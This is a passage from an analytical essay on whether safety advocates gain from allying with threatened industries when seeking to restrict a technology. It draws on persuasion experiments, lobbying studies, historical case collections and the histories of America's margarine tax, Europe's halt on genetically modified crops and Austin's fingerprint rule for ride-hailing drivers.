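Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selected coalitions by deciding at random who sees which message. Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026), in *Can interest groups shape public opinion?*, did this with 9,000 people, half in Germany and half in the United Kingdom, in May and June 2022. Each person read about a subsidy for electric cars or a tax on carbon dioxide. Some then saw a message in favour from Greenpeace alone, and others saw one from Greenpeace together with business groups, trade unions and other organisations. Other versions added a street protest or named no messenger, and the message came as text, a flyer or a video. The researchers asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the policy and whether they would sign a letter about it that would actually be sent to the minister.

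Every message raised support for the subsidy by a similar amount compared with a neutral description, including those from the broad coalition, Greenpeace alone and an anonymous flyer. For the carbon tax, most messages had no clear effect. A video raised stated support, and Greenpeace's endorsement made people more likely to sign the letter, but the coalition's endorsement did neither.

Earlier experiments had similar results. Hartmann and colleagues describe one by Leeper in the United States, in which neither naming an interest group nor adding more groups made arguments for immigration more persuasive. In Denmark, Junk and Rasmussen sent people online flyers about the privacy risks of smart televisions. Neither a single group's flyer nor a coalition's changed attitudes, but the single group's flyer did change people's consumer behavior.

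These results fit badly with one part of the economic theory. If a moral partner is worth money to a business because it makes voters more tolerant of a restriction, its name should change opinion, but Greenpeace's name added nothing to the argument for the subsidy. A business could then make the safety case itself, as the corn growers did for ethanol, and leave the advocates out. That conclusion may be too strong, because people in a survey see a message once, while Baptist ministers preached against drink every week to congregations that knew them. Greenpeace had also campaigned on climate change for so long that respondents may have thought of its arguments on their own.

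The experiment suggests why coalitions might still help in a legislature. Messages in favour of the subsidy raised people's estimate of how many others supported it by 7 to 12 points, depending on the messenger. Politicians have more use for such information than the public does, because they have to assemble a majority. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that a coalition may send different signals to policymakers and to the public.

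An endorsement may carry more weight when people don't expect it from the endorser. In 2011 the economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found that American newspaper readers gave less weight to a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat than to the same endorsement from a neutral or right-leaning paper. By that reasoning, a safety rule gains most from supporters who stand to lose by it, and threatened incumbents make poor endorsers because people expect their support, as when taxi drivers call self-driving cars dangerous.

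Disclosing who paid for a message can weaken it for the same reason. In an experiment published in 2013, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement by an outside group. Those who also learned who had paid for it thought better of the attacked candidate than those who did not. If safety advocates accept industry funding, opponents will probably publicize it, and the advocates will lose some of the credibility that made them useful partners.

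A frontier AI developer that asks for limits on its own products looks like a surprising endorser until voters hear that the limits might keep out its competitors, which makes it look self-interested. Hartmann and colleagues did not test a message of this kind, and the experiments they reviewed dealt with subjects such as trade, immigration and human rights, so any forecast of how voters would respond is guesswork.

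### Business influence and the meaning of success

Taken at face value, the statistical studies suggest that business has less influence over government than the theory of capture implies. Dwidar found that agencies did not favour business-dominated coalitions, and Lorenz found little return on campaign money. In earlier work on lobbying, Mahoney and Klüver each concluded that representing business made no difference to a group's success. *When and why does business lose* found that business had quite limited success in European Union lawmaking, and that this success depended on how much conflict there was over the proposal.

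The studies disagree partly because they examined different kinds of legislation. Stigler found the railways' advantage in a clause about how many stations a truck served. The MapLight data that Lorenz used covered only about 9% of the bills before Congress, chosen partly for the attention they received. Committees approved 21% of these bills, compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz argued that this selection probably made his estimated effects too small. It also left him with few of the little-noticed bills on which an industry might face no opposition. The obscure issues in Junk's study are more like those bills, and on them the narrow coalitions won.

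A harder problem is that Yandle and Dwidar would predict the same result. When agencies favour coalitions of unlike partners, Dwidar sees officials preferring informed proposals with broad support, which she called "a very good thing". Yandle would see officials rewarding self-interested businesses that had found moral allies. Deciding between these explanations would require reading the rules and judging whether they served the public, which none of these studies did. The shared wording in Dwidar's data does not settle the question either. When a company and a charity sign the same comment, text-matching software can link a sentence to the final rule but cannot show which of the two wanted it there.

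The usual measure of success, which Junk used, also favours compromise because it compares what a coalition asked for with what it got. Safety advocates who accepted a weaker text to keep their business partner, and then won that text, would score as highly as advocates who won everything they originally wanted. By this measure, the scrubber requirement was a success for both eastern coal producers and environmental groups, even though it was wasteful. In a separate survey about 50 European policy issues, Junk found that organisations that actively cooperated with others saw themselves as more influential. That result may be inflated, because people who have spent months on a joint campaign have some reason to believe that it worked.

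Few of the decisions in these samples resemble a ban on a new technology. Health was the most common subject of the rules Dwidar studied, because her years included rulemaking under the Affordable Care Act, and the bills Lorenz studied covered almost any subject Congress might discuss. A ban takes something away from people who may already be using it. The closest policy in the experiments was the carbon tax, which would have cost respondents money, and persuasion mostly failed on it. None of the studies of bills and rules checked whether a rule was still in force ten years later, or whether the business partner still supported it.

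## Collections of historical cases of restrained technology

Researchers who study bans on technology usually collect historical examples. Most of the recent collectors were thinking about AI and wanted to know whether people have ever turned down a technology that promised great profit or power. They rarely set out to ask whether a competing industry had helped block it, so their collections provide only indirect evidence about alliances between safety advocates and threatened industries.

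### Choosing the cases

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely course of AI. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then picked promising ones. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated geoengineering (here, spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also includes eleven plausible cases that it had not investigated, including airships and fracking.

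Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for cases of technological restraint that protesters might have caused. The essay replied to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had asked "Have we ever said no?" and concluded that general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread by default. Harrison objected that individual tinkerers developed many of those technologies, whereas a few very rich companies are developing AI. Harrison argued that better comparisons would resemble AI in who was building the technology, how much money and strategic advantage it offered, and whether people feared a catastrophe. Harrison chose six cases with protest movements: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Each case was researched for two to four hours. Harrison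 disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas used much broader criteria in *Paths Untaken* (2022), counting almost any delay or abandonment of a technology, whatever the cause. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. He compiled a working list of about 160 candidates and gave each subjective ratings for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI.

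In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016), a Harvard professor of international development, examined why people oppose useful inventions. He described nine cases from nearly 600 years: coffee, the printing press, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, refrigeration, recorded music, and genetically modified crops and animals. In a review titled *Of old habits and new ideas*, Popoola (2017) complained that Juma did not explain his selection, that most of the cases were American, and that the birth-control pill was missing.

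Juma's book and the AI Impacts collection give different impressions of whether technologies can be restrained, partly because their cases were chosen by how they ended. Seven of Juma's nine technologies are now part of ordinary life, so readers could easily conclude that opposition only delays a technology. AI Impacts looked for technologies that somebody gave up, and its cases make restraint look achievable.

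### The part played by business

For each case, AI Impacts recorded the main actors, the value they gave up, the period and an explanation, but it had no heading for who gained from the restraint. For geoengineering, its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) put benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and direct costs at $1 billion to $10 billion. It attributed the lack of progress to climate scientists, who long treated the subject as taboo, and to environmental groups that campaigned against particular experiments. It mentioned oil companies only as possible users, because cooling the planet might protect their market, and judged that their net gain would be marginal and that they would risk a backlash.

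If that account is right, safety advocates had no business partner when they stopped geoengineering experiments. Their opponents were also university scientists, who had no product to sell. Harrison noted that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies with large investments to protect.

Harrison asked how much commercial value each technology had and how strong its makers' lobby was, so business appears mostly as the opponent. One of the essay's main conclusions is that activists can overwhelm corporate interests, but its account of CFCs is less clear-cut. The chemical company DuPont came to support an international limit after realising that the limit could create a more profitable market for substitutes it was well placed to make. British aerosol makers also dropped their opposition after a consumer boycott organised by Friends of the Earth, but Harrison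 was unsure whether the boycott or changing profits had moved them. Harrison added that the most advanced AI models have no obvious substitute, which gives their makers much less reason to support a phase-out.

Maas paid more attention to states than to companies. He found that governments had dropped technologies because they seemed unworkable or too expensive, because officials were fighting each other, or because of diplomatic bargaining. He thought real concern about risk, treaty commitments, a country's standing or public pressure had been decisive in only a few cases. Private interests appear occasionally, as in the French hovertrain, whose failure he attributes to conflicts of interest among the state's elite.

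Juma's central argument was that people usually debate new technologies in terms of morality, health and the environment, but that there are often economic concerns behind these legitimate ones that nobody admits to. Thomas Edison, for example, had invested in direct current, and he and his supporters campaigned against alternating current by electrocuting animals in public to show that it was dangerous. According to Popoola's summary, Edison knew that alternating current was better and wanted only to delay it while he recovered his investment. A business that needs a few years to sell off old equipment will campaign as hard as one that wants a permanent ban, but it may abandon its alliance with safety advocates as soon as the equipment is gone.

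Juma also found unusually direct evidence of motive. The Cato Institute's review of his book, *Innovation and Its Enemies*, repeats his quotation from Don Young, a congressman from Alaska, about a company developing genetically modified salmon: "If I can keep this up long enough, I can break that company."

Juma's general thesis is harder to test. In The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, an interview about the book, he said that people resist loss, whether of income, identity, worldview or power. That definition covers almost any opponent of a technology. It also does not distinguish a dairy company, which loses sales to margarine, from a customer who simply distrusts margarine. The Cato review pointed out that economics explains the incumbents' opposition well enough, but that many people who would benefit from a technology also oppose it. Those people supply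 much of the moral support in a mixed coalition. Juma asked how innovators could win them over, not whether these opponents had gained anything by having the incumbents on their side.

### Counting only the wins

Political scientists have long worried about studies that choose cases by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes took three well-known studies in comparative politics that had done this, tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. She examined, for example, the idea that repressing labour helps poor countries develop. Finding repression in fast-growing countries cannot settle this, because slow-growing countries may have been just as repressive.

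The same mistake is easy to make with mixed coalitions. Suppose safety advocates run 100 campaigns with a business partner and 100 alone to restrict various technologies, and win 20 of each. The partner makes no difference to the true success rate, which is 20% either way.

Suppose a historian looks for these campaigns fifty years later. Laws are easy to find, so 18 of the 20 wins in each group turn up. Failures are harder to find, but advocates who campaigned alone published leaflets and held meetings, so 16 of their 80 failures survive in the record. The failed alliances were mostly private conversations and bills that never got a hearing, so only 4 of those 80 survive.

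| | Campaigns | Wins | True success rate | Campaigns found | Wins found | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a business partner | 100 | 20 | 20% | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Advocates alone | 100 | 20 | 20% | 34 | 18 | 53% |

The historian would wrongly conclude that campaigns usually succeed and that a partner raises the chance of success by 29 percentage points. If records of failed campaigns with and without partners had survived equally often, both success rates would still be far too high, but the comparison between them would be fair. A collection of only successes would be worse still, because its success rate would be 100% whatever the true rate was.

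Maas argued that historical memory is biased in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that states built and forget those they planned but never built, so they underestimate how often restraint happens. He is probably right about projects that governments or companies quietly dropped, since these leave no product and no law. But mixed coalitions work mainly through legislation, where a success leaves a statute but a failure often leaves little record. A researcher could therefore undercount restraint in general and still overestimate how often alliances succeed.

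Anyone compiling these cases must also decide how long a restriction has to last to count as a success. Suleyman considered the Ottoman Empire's long resistance to the printing press a failure because the press arrived in the end. Harrison replied that a delay can be valuable in itself, and that even a short pause in AI development might matter a great deal.

### Technologies that were easy to give up

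Some technologies would have failed commercially even without opposition. Harrison excluded Project Plowshare, an American plan to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, partly because it was expensive and not commercially viable. Harrison also left out the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that lost its government funding in 1971. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it, but its costs were rising quickly and its engineers had serious technical problems, so listing it as a victory for the coalition could be misleading.

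A technology of enormous value to society may offer little to any particular company. Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), which draws lessons from the three AI Impacts cases, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Covid-19 vaccines could have saved many thousands more lives had they arrived a month or two earlier, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra, because demand was not changing that quickly. Korzekwa could not tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

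Maas saw the same difficulty for AI. Restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way, and he thought this much less true of AI. Advocates should therefore give most weight to past restrictions on products that were already selling well. Those products are also the most likely to have hurt an established industry, so advocates will often have a potential business partner in the cases where restriction is hardest.

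Causes are also easy to misread. Maas wrote that electric cars lost ground in early twentieth-century America because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as plausible an explanation.

### What would have happened without the partner

Even a complete list of campaigns would not show what they caused. A law that passed with a company's support might have passed without it. Harrison tried to quantify the influence of protest as the difference between the chance of an outcome with protests and without them. The estimate was 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, but only 1 to 10 for the stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990.

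Harrison originally measured the effect of protests as 100% minus the chance of restriction without them. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that an event was not certain just because it happened. If a restriction had a 40% chance without protests and a 60% chance with them, the protests added 20 points, but the old formula would have credited them with 60. Harrison then changed the definition. Historians make the same error when they say that an industry "got" a law passed merely because it lobbied for the law and the law passed.

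In September 2011 British researchers postponed SPICE, a project due to test geoengineering equipment. The ETC Group, an environmental organisation, published an open letter against the project later the same day, so the letter cannot have caused the postponement, though the researchers had expected opposition of this kind. They cancelled the test the following April. The lead scientist attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest, because several of the engineers had applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon.

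Harrison made no such estimates for business partners, whose private meetings and money are harder to trace than a protest.

### A sounder comparison

Geddes held that testing a hypothesis requires defining the cases it should apply to, measuring the variables, and choosing a sample without regard to the outcome. For mixed coalitions, a researcher might take every bill to restrict a particular technology in the fifty American state legislatures over ten years, including those that never got a hearing. Before looking up the results, the researcher would identify which businesses stood to gain from each bill, whether or not they had signed anything. The researcher could then compare campaigns with and without an industry partner where the technology was earning similar amounts. The researcher would also need to follow each law for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, and judge separately whether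 its terms reduced the harm.

Cases in which an industry partner's interests changed suddenly would be especially useful. When a company's patent on a substitute expires, for example, the company has less reason to support a ban, but the danger is unchanged. If the law collapses soon afterwards, it probably depended on the company's support. State legislatures copy one another's bills, so fifty states would provide far fewer than fifty independent tests.

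Of the collections described here, AI Impacts came closest to this kind of comparison in its work on nuclear power, where Heninger compared countries that rejected the technology with France, which embraced it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) offers a model for choosing what to include. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and published her search terms and inclusion rules so that others can check her choices. She also argued that a historical case does not have to resemble AI closely to be useful, because learning why a successful policy would not transfer is useful too.

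No collection of this kind exists for alliances between safety advocates and threatened industries. Restrictions that passed but did not last are the nearest substitute for the missing record of failed campaigns, so the cases below include rules on ride-hailing, food and online gambling that were later reversed, as well as restrictions on margarine and genetically modified crops that lasted for decades. A reversal usually leaves a dated record of who changed sides and what had changed for them. Reversed restrictions cannot represent campaigns that failed in committee, because they all had enough support to pass.

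## Long-lasting restrictions on margarine and genetically modified crops

American dairy farmers won a federal tax on margarine in 1886, and it lasted 64 years. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and its farmers still grow very few of them. Two restrictions that lasted are not enough to judge how often such alliances succeed, but they can show what keeps a restriction in place.

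### The tax on margarine

The French inventor Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès developed margarine as a cheap substitute for butter, and it reached the United States in the 1870s. Within a decade, 37 American companies were making it, according to National Geographic. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter* puts US margarine exports at 39 million pounds a year by 1884, almost twice the country's butter exports.

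Dairy producers took their complaint to state legislatures. By the mid-1880s, 17 states regulated how sellers packed and labelled margarine, and seven banned it. As Sentient Media recounts, New York's highest court struck down the state's 1884 ban as disguised protection for the dairy industry, but the US Supreme Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania law.

Pure-food campaigners had a real fraud to complain about, since makers dyed their pale margarine yellow and some dealers sold it as butter. Reason's *The milk man cometh, and the Constitution goeth* adds that dairymen had long dyed winter butter to look like the best June butter, and "renovated" rancid butter to sell it again. Reformers concerned about food fraud could have objected to both industries, but Congress acted only against margarine.

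The federal law of August 1886 imposed a tax of two cents a pound on domestic margarine. The Senate Finance Committee's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* (1948) also lists annual licence fees of $600 for a manufacturer, $480 for a wholesaler and $48 for a retailer. These fees probably did more than the tax to keep margarine out of small shops. The retail fee added about 9 cents a pound for a grocer who sold 10 pounds a week, but less than half a cent a pound for one who sold 200.

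Lane (2022), in *Stomping the Margarine*, writes that the tax made margarine more expensive than butter. That is very unlikely to have been true everywhere, because the dairy lobby would then have had little reason to ask for more. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. By then 32 states, with about 80% of the population, had banned yellow margarine. A few had required makers to dye margarine pink.

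White margarine looked like lard, so banning yellow margarine came close to banning margarine altogether. By one widely repeated figure, annual sales fell from 120 million pounds to 48 million after the 1902 law. Buyers soon began colouring margarine at home, which avoided nearly ten cents a pound in tax. Makers packed a capsule of yellow dye with the white margarine for customers to knead in, according to National Review. A 1948 advertisement for the Delrich brand, which appears in Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink*, offered a "color berry". By 1915 the federal government was also sending margarine bootleggers to Leavenworth penitentiary, according to Reason's *The Butter Battle*.

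### How much of the health case was real

In the 1880s the way factories made margarine disgusted many people, though American Heritage judged the process fairly harmless by the standards of meatpacking plants. The dairy lobby later argued that margarine deprived children of vitamins. *The Butter Battle* quotes this warning and suggests that it persuaded Congress in 1886, but the word "vitamin" dates only from 1912.

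The vitamin argument had some merit, because butter contains vitamin A and margarine made from vegetable oil has little unless the maker adds it. A law concerned with nutrition would have required makers to add it. The 1902 tax depended on colour, so yellow margarine was taxed at 40 times the rate of equally nourishing white margarine.

The colour rule made more sense as a protection against fraud, since yellow dye let dealers pass margarine off as butter. But Congress could have dealt with the fraud in 1886 through less burdensome rules, much like those it adopted when it finally repealed the tax in 1950. Time's *Butter Fingers* reported that shops then had to sell margarine in conspicuously marked wrappers, and that restaurants had to label yellow margarine or serve it in triangles.

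The dairy industry won another major victory in 1923, when Congress banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with added vegetable oil. The case for this ban was even weaker than the case for restricting margarine. *The True Story of Carolene Products*, a legal history of the law, calls it "an utterly unprincipled example of special interest legislation".

Many twentieth-century margarines did turn out to be dangerous because they contained trans fats, which form when makers harden vegetable oil with hydrogen and which raise the risk of heart disease. The colour laws did nothing about this hazard, since margarine dyed at home contained as much trans fat as margarine sold yellow.

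### Cotton, soybeans and repeal

Margarine became much more popular during the Depression and wartime rationing, yet the tax stayed. Historians at the U.S. House of Representatives attribute the tax's eventual end to changes in manufacturing. As manufacturers used more American farm crops, members of Congress from the Midwest found that they represented soybean growers as well as dairy farmers, and they stopped voting as a bloc against margarine.

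The counter-lobby was well organised by 1948. That May the Senate Finance Committee heard from the president and the secretary of the American Soybean Association, along with associations of wholesale and retail grocers, the League of Women Voters and Consumers Union. Senator Elmer Thomas's file on the repeal includes correspondence with the National Cotton Council and the cotton ginners of Oklahoma, whose members had cottonseed to sell for oil, and with the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and several dairy groups.

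Consumers also wanted repeal. Gallup's *Americans Favored Margarine Tax Repeal* describes a 1948 poll that found 69% in favour. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the farmers, because both grew during the same decade. Canada offers a rough comparison, because it grew no cotton and few soybeans, so margarine had no comparable farm lobby there. It banned margarine from 1886 to 1948, except for a period around the First World War, and the national ban ended only through a ruling by the Supreme Court of Canada. Dupré's *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (1999) attributes both countries' rules to pressure from interest groups.

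When federal repeal took effect on 1 July 1950, 16 American states still banned yellow margarine and six still taxed it. Minnesota and Wisconsin, both dairy states, kept their bans longest, and Classic City News reports that these had gone by 1967. In 2011, Wisconsin restaurants still could not serve margarine in place of butter unless the customer asked for it.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

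Genetic modification (GM) lets breeders insert a gene, often from another species, into a plant. The first GM crops to sell widely either made their own insecticide or survived a weedkiller sprayed on the field. A 1990 EU directive required companies to get approval before selling a GM crop, and any member state could object. A state could also provisionally ban an approved crop if it had a justifiable reason to think the crop was harmful.

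The first American shipments of GM soybeans and maize reached Europe at the end of 1996. Lynch and Vogel (2001) recount in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that GM varieties made up only about 2% of the American soybean harvest, but European retailers demanded that exporters keep them separate. The German division of Unilever cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes of soybeans. Monsanto, the American company that dominated GM seeds, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France in 1998. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it.

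Supermarkets acted faster than governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced a range of products without GM soya, and Sainsbury's and others then removed GM ingredients from their own brands. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rethinking the Regulation of Bioengineered Crops* argues that the hostility shoppers expressed in surveys had little effect on what they bought, and that the chains acted because they feared protests against their brands. Either way, campaigners had found commercial partners that could keep a product off the shelves without a law. Campaigners had a similar success in the United States, where McDonald's declined to buy Monsanto's GM potatoes, partly because activists threatened to picket, and Monsanto dropped the product.

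According to the agricultural economist Justus Wesseler, five EU member states declared in June 1999 that they would block new GM approvals. By September 2000 the EU had approved no new GM seeds for more than two years.

Farmers were divided over GM crops. The French campaigner José Bové led a radical farmers' union against them, but the main French union supported the approval of insect-resistant maize in 1996, and large farming interests in Britain favoured GM seeds. Lynch and Vogel found little sign that farmers gained from the restrictions. Europe grew nearly all the maize it needed and hardly any soybeans, so imports competed little with its own crops, and limiting them raised the price of animal feed. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999.

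### The interest of the pesticide makers

Insect-resistant GM crops need less spraying, so they can reduce insecticide sales. In *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015), Zilberman, Graff and colleagues reported that sales of farm chemicals fell by 10% around 2000 while farmers spent the money on GM seeds with pest-control traits. Many of the companies losing sales were European, and most of the GM seed companies were American. Zilberman and colleagues argued that European chemical companies therefore had reason to support restrictions, at least until they could catch up or Monsanto's patents ran out.

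Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) gave another reason why even a company with its own GM seeds might tolerate strict rules. Most governments regulate GM crops much as they regulate pesticides, with an expensive approval for each product, rather than as they regulate new seed varieties. This fixed cost is hardest for small sellers and universities to afford. In India, Monsanto and its partner Mahyco had no patent on the gene in their insect-resistant cotton, yet they had almost no competition from 2002 to 2006 because only their version had government approval. Rival seed companies could use the gene, but they had to repeat the safety tests or pay for Monsanto and Mahyco's data.

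The customers who lose from these restrictions are scattered. Graff and colleagues estimated that each American consumer gained less than $2 a year from insect-resistant maize, although together consumers gained more than half a billion dollars. They also suggested that public unease about GM crops benefits the established companies because it helps to maintain the barriers.

Lynch and Vogel's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that pesticide makers wanted the European halt. Novartis, Rhône-Poulenc, AgrEvo and Zeneca were European companies that had developed GM crops themselves, and they had the same trouble selling them in Europe as Monsanto. From the start, European biotechnology companies had asked for the lightest possible rules and opposed mandatory labels.

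The economists showed that pesticide makers had a motive to lobby for the halt, but not that any of them did. A weaker version of their argument may still be right. A company that sells both insecticide and GM seeds loses less from a ban than one that sells only seeds, so it may oppose the ban less strongly. This is almost impossible to check, because nobody records the lobbying a company decided not to do.

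Corporate mergers later provided a rough test of whether European chemical companies had been holding back GM crops until they owned the technology. If they had, the rules should have loosened considerably after Bayer, a German pesticide maker, bought Monsanto in 2018. In 2026 the EU did ease its rules for some gene-edited plants, but the older kinds of GM crop still face the strict ones.

### Mad cow disease and public distrust

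Lynch and Vogel put more weight on BSE, or mad cow disease. The British government had insisted for years that infected beef was no danger to people, and the European Commission had accepted its assurances. In 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE. American GM soybeans arrived a few months later. Between 1996 and 1998 the share of Britons who strongly opposed GM foods rose from 29% to 40%.

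This explains the timing well, but BSE cannot be the whole explanation. In a 1995 survey, before the announcement, 57% of Germans and 48% of the Dutch called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 21% of Americans. Graff and colleagues cite other research that found European and American attitudes differed little at first.

A ban on growth hormones in beef suggests that the EU could maintain a food restriction without an industry partner. Consumer groups pressed for the ban, which took effect in 1989, and both European cattle farmers and the European companies that made the hormones opposed it. The EU refused to lift the ban after the World Trade Organization ruled against it and the United States put punitive tariffs on about $100 million of European exports, and it is still in force. If public distrust was enough to sustain the hormone ban, the GM restrictions probably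 did not need secret help from pesticide makers either.

### The trade ruling, the opt-out and gene editing

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the EU's halt on GM approvals. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had delayed approvals without justification from 1999 to 2003, and that bans in several countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM foods were safe, and it left the EU's approval system in place.

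The EU had already begun approving some GM products for import, so the ruling changed little on European farms. The Congressional Research Service (2009) still described the EU's approach as an obstacle to American exports. According to Wesseler's figures, France grew 21,147 hectares of GM crops in 2007 and none in the following years. By 2009, Spain had about four-fifths of the EU's remaining 94,750 hectares.

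A 2015 directive then allowed EU member states to ban the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries and several regions soon did so. Governments no longer needed evidence of danger to keep a ban, so bans became easier to defend and less closely tied to safety.

The EU's first large retreat from its restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops concerned gene editing. Newer techniques such as CRISPR can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's own genes, without adding any from another species. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that divides plants edited this way into two categories (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). If a plant has a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, regulators will treat it like an ordinary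 plant after checking that it qualifies. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force. Organic farming remains a point of contention, and the EU still has no path for gene-edited farm animals.

According to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), a coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the EU's regulation on new genomic techniques (NGTs) after more than eight years of negotiation. In a statement on EUbusiness, opponents complained that the European Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The regulation allows companies to patent gene-edited plants, although the Parliament says safeguards will keep them affordable for farmers.

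Europe Sun reported that, at Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide cannot use the simplified path. Pesticide makers have little reason to want both exclusions, because insecticidal plants reduce their sales while weedkiller-tolerant plants can increase sales of the matching weedkiller. The influence of environmental groups explains both exclusions better, since these groups oppose heavy use of chemicals on farms and distrust engineered pesticides.

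The older rules kept GM crops out of most European fields, as Greenpeace and its allies wanted. But they applied to plants based on how breeders had made them, not on what the plants did. Graff and colleagues point out that breeders can also produce weedkiller-tolerant crops by inducing mutations, and that such crops reached the market without GM review. Whether the older rules served safety therefore depends on which danger worried people, and they left a gap if the worry was heavier spraying.

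### What kept the two restrictions in place

Dairy farmers never had a reason to leave the alliance. Butter competed with margarine throughout the 64 years of the tax, which margarine makers paid, so it was always worth defending. European supermarkets had a smaller stake, mainly in avoiding protests, but keeping GM ingredients out cost them little while alternatives were easy to buy. Environmental groups also had a stake. Zilberman and colleagues cite a study which found that the anti-GM campaign helped to rescue Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble.

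Both restrictions also stayed in place unless lawmakers or regulators acted. Congress had to pass a new law to end the margarine tax, and state colour bans survived its repeal. In Europe a GM crop stays off the market until the authorities approve it, so opponents only have to prevent a decision. Zilberman and colleagues, drawing on work by Swinnen and others, describe how strict rules adopted after a food scare can outlast it, because consumers and producers who have adjusted to the rules may resist changing them.

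The restrictions also spared the domestic groups best able to fight them. Europe continued to import GM cotton and GM livestock feed, and as much as 80% of the soybeans it bought from the United States went to animals. Livestock farmers therefore had less reason to object than they would have had under a complete ban. Most of the remaining losers were American exporters, who could not vote in Europe, and shoppers who would otherwise have saved a little on food.

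In both cases the rules loosened after organised domestic farmers stood to gain from the change. Soybean and cotton growers wanted to sell oil to margarine makers, and European farm organisations wanted access to gene-edited seeds that competitors abroad could already use. Advocates who want a restriction to last should therefore watch for new suppliers to the restricted industry, especially in the districts of politicians who protect the rule.

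## Restrictions on ride-hailing, food and online gambling that were undone

Congress repealed its tax on margarine after 64 years. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food was in force for four weeks before a federal law replaced it, and Austin's fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers lasted about a year after the city's voters chose to keep them. Two American limits on gambling lasted much longer than the Vermont and Austin rules, but daily betting developed under an exemption from one, and the Supreme Court struck down the other.

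### Austin's fingerprint checks

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint-based criminal background checks. Uber and Lyft ran their own checks and wanted a city rule without the fingerprint requirement. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, they gathered more than 25,000 certified signatures, which forced the council either to adopt their version or to put it to a public vote. Fortune (2016) noted that no major American city had voted on such rules before.

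On 7 May 2016, Austin voters rejected Proposition 1 by 56% to 44%. It would have replaced the city council's ride-hailing rule with Uber and Lyft's own. The companies had spent $8.7 million promoting it, when the previous record for an Austin campaign was $1.2 million, and their opponents had $132,000. After the vote, Uber and Lyft suspended service in the city.

Taxi companies had an obvious interest in the result. The Independent reported that Austin already required similar checks of taxi and limousine drivers, so the council was extending the incumbents' rule to the newcomers. Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball* traced the $132,000 raised to defend the rule to about 500 individual contributions, or roughly $260 each. Taxi owners may have been among the donors, but a campaign financed by a worried taxi industry would probably have had more to spend.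 Campaign filings would not show who had lobbied the council in 2015. On this evidence, the taxi trade benefited from the rule but played little or no part in defending it.

The case for the rule was reasonable but unproven. Supporters thought city-run checks would be safer than the companies' own. Huey Rey Fischer, who worked for the companies' campaign group, told The Texas Tribune (2016) that the campaign money would easily have paid for the checks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?* put the price of a check at about $40, so the campaign's $8.6 million would have covered about 215,000 drivers. Fischer objected that fingerprinting discriminated against people of colour and that too few drivers would sign up. The worry about recruiting drivers is harder to dismiss, since many work only a few hours a week. But Uber was operating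 in Houston, which also required fingerprints.

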